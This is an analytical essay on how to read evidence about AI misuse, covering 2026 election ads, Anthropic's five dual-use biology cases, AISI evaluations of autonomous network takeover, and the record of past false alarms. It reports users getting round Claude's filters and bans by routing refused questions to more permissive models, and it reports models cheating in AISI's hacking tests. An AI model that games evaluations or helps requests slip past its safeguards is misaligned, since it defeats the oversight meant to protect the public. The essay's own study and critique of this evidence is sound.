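Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements for the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements. In October, Rogelberg (2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project had by then counted 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political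 Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

Much of this is not misuse, since a campaign can use AI to avoid paying for a film crew. Some of it is hard to classify. For example, PolitiFact describes a Republican advertisement in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reads out posts that the real Talarico had written.

The description of 2024 is still accurate after these developments. AI fakes were a small part of the deception that year, and nobody has shown that they changed a result. The point about distribution is also still correct, since campaigns had to pay $187 million to show voters their AI advertisements. But it is less reassuring than it was, because the 2024 argument was mostly about tricksters and foreign agents who struggle to find an audience, while a campaign can buy one, including voters who would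 never have looked for its message.

The scarcity of AI content was half of Stockwell's explanation for the quiet of 2024, but such content is no longer scarce, at least in American advertising. Citing the 2024 findings as evidence about elections in general therefore relies on a condition that no longer holds. Inferring from the spending that AI swayed the midterms would be just as hasty, because the totals measure what campaigns bought rather than how people voted. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* also points to growing evidence that such ads can backfire on the candidates who use them.

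### Biology and the missing epidemic

In biology, by contrast, there are very few opportunities, and there seems to be no recorded attack involving AI. The chapter on biological risks by Bengio and colleagues describes no attack in which anyone used AI, and Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes worrying research but no attack. Neither proves that none has happened. Investigators might not learn that a poisoner had consulted a chatbot, and Anthropic points out that the deliberate release of a virus that already circulates naturally would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. Safeguards may also have stopped some attempts. But even if there have been no mass-casualty attacks, that rules out only a danger far greater than most serious warnings describe.

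It may be more useful to look for preparations than for attacks, because preparations are probably more common. But they happen in private, and when they involve AI, often in conversations that only the company running the model can read.

### Five cases that only Anthropic could see

On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

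In one case, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and better evade immunity. The application presented the scientists as civilians, but the work was to be done at a military institute. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later modified the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

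Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the models' help was mainly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The two remaining scientists were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One of them told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in official progress reports.

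Anthropic does not claim that any of the five intended harm. It takes the cases as evidence of serious dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons) by people linked to hostile states who routinely get around its controls, "not of the imminence" of a biological threat. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* was less careful and treated weapons research as established, whereas Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, wrote of "potential instances". In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found it concerning that a military institution was trying to enhance a virus. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist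 who saw the report before publication, thought it gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors were secretly seeking help from advanced AI.

Other experts saw little that was suspicious. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz observes that all the pathogens are current public health threats, and that the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. He thinks the secrecy could be a sign of a weapons programme, or could just mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their work. To tell which, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and whether their country has an active weapons programme. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

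The innocent explanation accounts for much of the evidence. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to get around the block, whether they are developing a weapon or a vaccine. Evasion alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change the estimate of what these scientists were doing. The request for vague progress reports is stronger evidence because fewer ordinary scientists would make it, though some might to protect unpublished work. Anthropic also picked the cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

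The cases are stronger evidence about what the public record leaves out. Until September, someone who searched it for signs that scientists were covertly using Claude to plan work on enhanced viruses would have found nothing from Anthropic, the one company that knew. Finding nothing would not have shown that it wasn't happening. Anthropic can't see everything either, since some of the traffic came through a service that keeps no data, and it has no access to what people ask other companies' models. Publication was also voluntary. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credits Anthropic for catching the attempts and disclosing them, but calls it "bad news" that such efforts depend on a company's goodwill.

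If every large provider regularly looked for misuse and published the results, even finding none would be informative. Suppose reviewers examined 3,000 accounts that had asked about dangerous pathogens and found that none belonged to someone preparing an attack. By the rule of three, the true share of attackers among such accounts would probably be below one in 1,000. That would be stronger evidence than another year without an epidemic, as long as the reviewers could recognise an attacker. Anthropic could not determine what some of these scientists intended, even with thousands of their messages.

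## Inferring from today's systems to later ones

Trials and incident records can only cover models that already exist. Much of the dispute is about models that nobody has built yet, and each side gets from one to the other by an inference it seldom spells out. The reassuring inference is:

1. Current models give attackers little help.
2. Later models will be like current ones in the respects that matter.
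3. Therefore later models will give attackers little help, and the danger is speculative.

The alarming inference is:

1. Models' scores on tests of dangerous skills are rising fast.
2. They will keep rising.
3. Higher scores lead to more harm.
4. Therefore more harm will follow.

Computer security is a good field for checking these premises. Researchers have tested models on hacking tasks since 2023, and real attacks are common enough to count.

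### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken had hundreds of observations and no exceptions, but it went wrong because it didn't know why the man was feeding it. If it had known, it would have realised that every meal brought its death closer.

The story shows how the second premise of the reassuring inference can fail. A long run of harmless models is good evidence about the next one only if whatever made them harmless still applies. If they were harmless because they lost track of what they were doing after a few steps of an attack, then how many steps the latest model can manage matters more than how many harmless models came before it.

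The comparison with AI fails in several places. The chicken saw only the food, whereas researchers can measure what each model can do, which is rather like letting the chicken weigh itself and read the farmer's accounts. The chicken also learned nothing from its first bad day, because it was the last. A bank that loses money to an AI-aided fraud can tighten its checks the next morning, and small attacks on computers will probably come before ruinous ones. (A man-made epidemic might give no such warning, so the story fits biology better.)

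Russell's story shows that this kind of inference can fail, but it gives no reason to think it will fail for AI, because Russell chose the ending. A pet parrot that is fed every day until it dies of old age reasons exactly as the chicken did, and is right.

It doesn't favour the other side either, because predicting that scores will keep rising is also induction. A chick that kept gaining 60 grams a day would weigh 22 kilograms after a year, which is more than any chicken weighs. Predicting whether growth will continue requires some idea of what is driving it.

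### What the experts said in early 2024

In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts that it linked to government hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The hackers had mostly used its models for routine tasks such as translation, background research and fixing code. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental" help beyond what ordinary tools offered.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published a more detailed forecast the month before, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covers the following two years and assesses each kind of attacker and each stage of an attack separately. The NCSC expected novices to gain a lot at phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files) but nothing at lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network), where it expected even the most skilled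 states to gain very little. It also expected that finding flaws and writing malicious software would continue to depend on human experts, and that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025.

The NCSC thought it "almost certain" that AI would make attacks more numerous and more damaging. It also said that its forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in AI, and that readers should keep this assumption under review. It avoided the reassuring inference by stating how long its judgement was meant to last and what would overturn it.

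In a second assessment in 2025, the NCSC expected that, up to 2027, AI would improve existing methods of attack "rather than creating novel threat vectors", as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The agency also judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of states and other groups to break into systems.

### The AI Security Institute's record

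The longest public series of tests comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced models. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. By the end of 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed half.

Progress on harder tasks was more abrupt. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of them. These tasks are self-contained puzzles in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. A real attack combines many such steps, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20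 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 on average.

Within weeks, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

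AISI measures the pace of change by estimating each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. The revision greatly affects forecasts, because two years of growth would multiply the horizon by 8 at the slower rate and by about 34 at the faster one.

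The estimate has several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only somewhat more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest, and just six tasks take a human eight hours or more. But the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's software engineering tests imply a similar 4.2 months.

Progress soon exceeded even the faster trend. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to about 45 minutes by the spring of 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI could no longer measure the model's horizon properly because none of its tasks were hard enough. AISI said it was unclear whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

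The newest result comes from a harder simulation called Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route deliberately left open by AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model released only in July, failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the simulation and expected it to remain difficult for some time. A typical success by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $168 in computing.

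Other tests show a large improvement but also a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests on real software and hardware. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category. (Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are probably rough.)

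In computer security, the second premise of the reassuring inference turned out to be false. The NCSC had expected novices to gain nothing from AI at the lateral movement stage, but three months after the forecast period ended, a model took over an entire simulated network by itself. The first premise of the alarming inference is true, and the second has fit the evidence well so far. But AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and we can't tell from the results where the growth will stop.

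### What the simulations left out

The Last Ones, a simulated network, was easier to attack than most real ones in some important ways. It was small and weakly defended, and the model began with access to it. No defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable business networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

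Zero Energy addresses only part of this objection. It had automated security controls, and experts had reviewed its design, but it had no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most company networks, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so Thesis9 compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break into one from outside.

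The test also ran with OpenAI's safeguards off. A criminal who uses the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has to get past its filters and monitoring. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for security professionals it has approved.

Some features of the tests raise scores and others lower them. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some successes may come from shortcuts that would not exist in a real network. But its time-horizon tests limit how much computing a model can use on each task, and the models do better with more. AISI describes the Zero Energy result as a lower bound.

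Other evidence is closer to the real world. A commentary by RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI system outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) on live company networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that experts at the security firm XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at spotting flaws in code but mediocre at some tasks that required judgement.

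### AI in real attacks

The third premise of the alarming inference, that higher scores lead to more harm, is the hardest to establish. Some harm has occurred. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it disclosed a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state group. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes that the attackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the operation. But they got into only a few targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

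In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. They mostly used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. These break-ins are evidence that the models' skills carry over to real networks, or at least to poorly secured ones, although they were not misuse because nobody intended them.

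The overall number of attacks is more reassuring. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, Financial Times, 21 November 2026) cites figures from Charl van der Walt, who leads security research at Orange Cyberdefense. Van der Walt's team tracks extortion attacks, in which hackers steal data for sale or ransom. It counted roughly 1,500 in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the 2026 attackers may have used AI tools, but the team found no attack that AI had run by itself.

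At that rate, 2026 will end with about 10,000 attacks, 41% more than in 2025. But the count had already grown by an average of 36% a year since 2020, and van der Walt's explanations include the growth of cryptocurrencies and of professional crime. AI may have contributed to the rise, since chatbots were available for the second half of that period. Still, there is no jump in the count like the one in AISI's tests. Martin similarly observes that in the months after June 2026, software makers issued security fixes at record rates, but nobody saw a comparable rise in attacks.

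Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher and former hacker, told Wilson that criminals mostly use AI for phishing, because they have no reason to spend money on finding new flaws when they "can just get in for free". A model that finds more unknown flaws doesn't help most criminals much, because a shortage of them was never what held them back. Hutchins makes an exception for the most capable states, which he suspects are saving their best discoveries for later. With them, he says, "we don't really see what they have, only what they use". The lack of attacks using such discoveries is therefore weak evidence about what those states could do.

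Another reason for caution is that the count to September mostly covers a period when criminals could not freely use anything like the models that did so well in the tests. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 companies in April, and other leading models had safeguards. An attacker who wanted a powerful model without restrictions would probably have needed an open one, and in July 2026 AISI found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

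That has begun to change. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model, downloadable since November, matches an Anthropic model from June on three new simulations. Neither model could complete the hardest one. If attacks don't increase during 2027, the sceptics will have considerably better evidence than the record so far provides.

The practitioners Wilson interviewed are concerned but not apocalyptic. Robert Lee, who runs the security firm Dragos, says the situation is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but "worse than most people realise". He thinks the focus on theoretical disasters distracts people from the cybercrime and cyberwarfare that AI already assists. Van der Walt thinks AI is revealing security problems more than causing them. The experts think the biggest shift so far is in attacks on industrial equipment, which used to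 take specialised knowledge and months of planning. In one case this year, hackers turned up the temperature in hundreds of supermarket freezers across Europe.

Defensive work can also cause harm, a possibility that neither inference includes. Companies are using AI to find flaws in their own software faster than they can safely fix them. According to American officials, the rush to install fixes caused outages in November that cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries and grounded all air traffic in the United States.

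People have predicted a digital catastrophe for thirty years, and public warnings often don't explain how a capability would lead to harm. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that more than 100 people signed an open letter warning that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks. The tests support the claim that such attacks could happen, but a claim that they will happen would also need evidence about attackers' motives, their access to models and the defences they would meet.

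The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) shows a similar difference between its headline and the advice it reports. The NCSC said that Britain should be prepared for such an attack, and it can be sensible to prepare for something that will probably not happen.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a general explanation for the gap between capability and effect. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, getting people to use the product, and reorganising institutions around it. Benchmarks mostly track the first step, which is also the fastest. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories and retrained their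 workers.

They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulation, liability and the need for reliability slow adoption. They also think test scores exaggerate practical usefulness, because tests mostly cover the parts of a job that are easy to measure. A lawyer's job, for example, involves much more than answering bar exam questions.

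Narayanan and Kapoor argue that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection against misuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would put more effort into defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and browser warnings. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to search their software for flaws before they release it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour making society more resilient over restricting who can have powerful models, because they consider such restrictions fragile and likely to concentrate power. If they are right, a better model is only one of several conditions for an increase in harm, and society has time to work on the others.

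The events of 2026 partly support them. The criminals Hutchins describes have been slow to adopt AI because their old methods still work. Defenders have also benefited, since companies with early access to Mythos Preview found many thousands of serious flaws within weeks. Some found twice as many as they normally would in a year, according to Anthropic's Logan Graham, quoted in The Decoder.

But the obstacles that slow a hospital or a bank don't all apply to a criminal. A gang doesn't need a regulator's approval, and it can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten if it can easily try again. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt does the attacker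 little harm. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action.

If Chismon is right, slow institutions protect the public from a hospital's hasty use of AI but leave the hospital more exposed to attackers who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply, correctly, that this strengthens the case for investing in defence. But it also makes their account less reassuring, because they predict a delay between capability and harm without showing that defenders will use the delay well.

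Another objection is that the argument from slow adoption is much weaker for rare disasters, such as an attack on a power grid or the release of a pathogen, than for common crimes such as extortion. The average speed of adoption matters a great deal for economic change because a technology transforms an economy only when millions of people adopt it, but a catastrophic attack needs only one capable group.

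Critics have also questioned whether adoption is slow. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, replied in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve, and that sufficiently capable AI would overcome many of the obstacles itself. In a later guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first point by distinguishing between trying a chatbot and reorganising one's work around it. The second point depends on how capable AI becomes. In a joint statement with several of these critics in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a system able to do essentially everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they doubt that it will.

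So their thesis is conditional, and the growth in AI hacking skills is relevant to the condition. Those skills improved faster than AISI expected, but fast progress was always more likely in hacking than in, say, running a hospital, because hacking has clear goals and is easy to practice.

### How to date a null result

A null result describes particular models at a particular time, so anyone who cites one should name the models, say when researchers tested them, and work out how old they are now. RAND's study of biological attack plans, published in January 2024, tested models from the summer of 2023. It was already about six months out of date when it appeared, and someone who cites it in December 2026 is describing models more than three years old.

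The next step is to ask how fast the relevant ability has been changing. If it doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

AISI's two estimates for hacking give these figures for the growth in the length of task that the best models can complete:

| Age of the tested models | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
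| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times |

The table is a rough guide to how soon a null result about hacking needs rechecking. A model that can complete tasks 34 times as long is not 34 times as dangerous, and it may be no more dangerous if attackers lack something else they need. These rates also don't apply to other fields. Newer models have improved at biology too, but researchers there have used different measures.

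A finding about today's systems sometimes goes out of date almost immediately. Suppose AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy in July 2026 and announced that no model could break in. GPT-6 Astra, which existed by the end of September, broke in on every completed run. The Five Eyes intelligence partners had warned in June that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

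An old null result is still evidence, because some parts of it stay true as models change. In the Active Site trial, the models' wrong advice about DNA was specific to the models of mid-2025, but a new model doesn't change the share of beginners who could grow cells without AI. Alarming results go out of date too. A demonstration that a model can exploit a certain flaw matters much less once everyone has fixed the flaw.

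METR's research on programmers is a useful comparison from outside the misuse debate. In early 2025 it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

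METR started a second study that August with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others did not submit the tasks for which they most wanted it. The slowdown of early 2025 may well have been real, but it was a poor guide to the tools of a year later. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed may hold for longer, and it is a reason to be wary of hackers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

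## False alarms and the record of past warnings

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so many people judge forecasts about AI by how earlier forecasts turned out. Huang argues this way when he complains about the "horrible" track record of those who foresee doom. The reasoning is that people have predicted disaster from one new technology after another, and the disasters did not come, so the one they now expect from AI probably won't either.

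The share of past warnings that came true is a reasonable starting point for judging a new one. It would be our best estimate of the chance that the new warning comes true if we knew only that somebody had given it. But the share depends on which past warnings we count.

### Which warnings to count

In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) recalls a childhood warning that sitting too close to the television would make everyone blind. Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, compares the fear of AI to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Someone who counts only cases like these will conclude that warnings are nearly always wrong, but would conclude that they are nearly always right after starting with asbestos, tobacco and the ozone layer.

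Statisticians call the set of past cases behind such an estimate a reference class, and a new case usually belongs to several. A warning that AI will help hackers is about a new technology, about computers and about crime, and each class may have a different record. The fairest approach is to choose cases by features that people could see when the warning was given, such as whether anyone had tested the mechanism, and to settle the list before looking at the outcomes. Lists made from memory rarely meet this standard, because people tend to remember spectacular false alarms, which make good stories, and to forget warnings they heeded in time.

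In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments regulated a minor or nonexistent danger. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

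| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

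The critics' lists contained seven times as many real dangers as confirmed false alarms, so anyone who cites such a list against a new warning should check the cases first.

However, the review doesn't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. It excluded 11 alarms because no regulation followed, which makes sense in a study of excessive regulation. One of these was the warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no such link, so the warning was false in the ordinary sense, and it led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. If all 11 were false, which is unlikely, there would be 15 false alarms. The review also favours the warnings by counting a case as undecided when the evidence is inconclusive, however weak the original alarm was. Some of the 32 undecided cases will probably turn out to be false alarms too.

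The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation, so the review tests those critics' judgement and doesn't measure how often warnings in general are false. The bias could go either way, because the critics presumably chose the cases that looked most clearly false but would have missed the many scares that nobody remembers. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators missed, but they didn't count the missed dangers in a comparable way. The agency's first volume had 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, and all of them were about missed dangers.

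### The boy who cried wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy amuses himself by shouting that a wolf is attacking the sheep. The villagers run to help, find no wolf, and eventually stop coming. Then a wolf arrives and the boy shouts, but nobody believes him, even though his earlier false alarms did not show that the sheep were safe.

The villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" were right to trust the boy less. Suppose a wolf comes on one night in 50. The boy always shouts when it does, but he also shouts on one in five of the other nights. In 500 nights there are 10 wolves and 108 shouts, so about 91% of his shouts are false alarms. A shout is still useful information, because it raises the chance of a wolf from 2% to about 9%. Whether a 9% chance is enough to justify getting up depends on how much the villagers value their sheep and their sleep.

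If the boy shouted at random, his shouts would carry no information, and the chance of a wolf would stay at 2% rather than fall to zero. A warning from someone with a bad record should therefore raise our estimate of the danger by less, but the bad record is not evidence of safety. The villagers could also have looked for tracks or counted the sheep, which would have given them evidence that didn't depend on the boy's honesty.

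Unlike the false alarms in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", warnings about AI come from many people with different records. One researcher's failed forecasts of doom are no reason to discount warnings from a laboratory that has never made such a forecast.

### GPT-2

Sceptics often mention GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in early 2019. It was a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT and could continue text in a fairly convincing style. OpenAI released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. Newspapers turned this into a story about an AI too dangerous to release.

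OpenAI then released larger versions in stages so that it could look for misuse before each step. In August it published the third of the four sizes, with 774 million parameters, and said it planned to release the full model within months unless a partner's findings or malicious use changed its mind. Announcing this was good practice because it let everyone know what evidence could change the plan.

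Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype, and others complained that they couldn't study a model they didn't have. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed.

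In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and its findings, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but had not shown that anyone had tried.

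OpenAI acknowledged that the finding had limits. Its full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes monitoring online forums, where a state's hackers are unlikely to discuss their plans. The full model was also unavailable for most of the nine months, so the lack of misuse was mainly evidence about the smaller models. Students had by then built their own copies, so withholding the model can't have stopped a determined group for long.

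The full GPT-2 model has been free to download since November 2019, and no serious harm traced to it seems to be on record. The feared wave of misuse didn't arrive even after OpenAI stopped withholding the model, so it is hard to credit the company's caution with preventing it. Criminals soon had better models to choose from, which may be part of the reason, but it is fair to conclude that the alarm about GPT-2 itself was false.

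The list of feared uses was a reasonable forecast about the technology, but it was applied to the wrong model. OpenAI said in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as language models became "more reliable and coherent". Later models did improve in that way, and state hackers, fraudsters and the operator of a network of fake dating profiles have since used them.

The GPT-2 case is relevant again because Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Häggström (2026) says in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* that the company considered the model too dangerous for public release. The evidence of danger was stronger than in 2019, when it consisted of GPT-2 text that people found fairly credible. A government institute had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network.

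### Thirty years of cyber-doom

Sean Lawson, who has studied the American debate about cybersecurity, thinks that warnings of an AI-caused digital catastrophe follow an old pattern. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a disaster. The companies thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they expected it within 6 to 12 months. They were also "racing to educate members of Congress".

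In the script Lawson describes, catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. Journalists then report the scenario as if it were evidence. Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. In the 1990s RAND turned it into a planning method. In an exercise published in 1996, RAND imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. He lists several other exercises and dramas, including Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout.

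Lawson complains that an exercise can also work as marketing aimed at Congress, though he doesn't object to planning and accepts that some war games are serious research. His warning is fair, because a blackout scenario imagined by a company's staff is no more evidence of a blackout than any other story.

The argument is weaker as a prediction that the catastrophe won't come. An exercise is usually not a forecast, so one whose scenario never happened is not a failed prediction. Lawson does not count actual predictions and how they turned out. His list also mixes military exercises with television programmes and advertisements for security firms. Some of the exercises did produce evidence. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team used ordinary hacking tools to get into real Pentagon computers.

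Even if there was no catastrophe in those thirty years, the true rate could still be as high as one a decade, by the rule of three. There was also serious damage during that time. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world and did damage that a White House assessment put at about $10 billion. That fell far short of ending civilisation, but it would be odd to call everyone who had warned of serious attacks an alarmist.

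More importantly, the attackers in those years were human. AI systems that can take over a simulated company network by themselves first appeared in 2026, and so far they have done it only where no security team was there to stop them. The warnings may sound the same as in 1996 even though the facts behind them have changed. Lawson's argument would be stronger if the old warnings had also been based on measured abilities like these and had still proved wrong. However, the record of real attacks shows no jump so far, so the new facts make a catastrophe more plausible but don't show that one will happen within a year. The companies' own deadline falls between April and October 2027.

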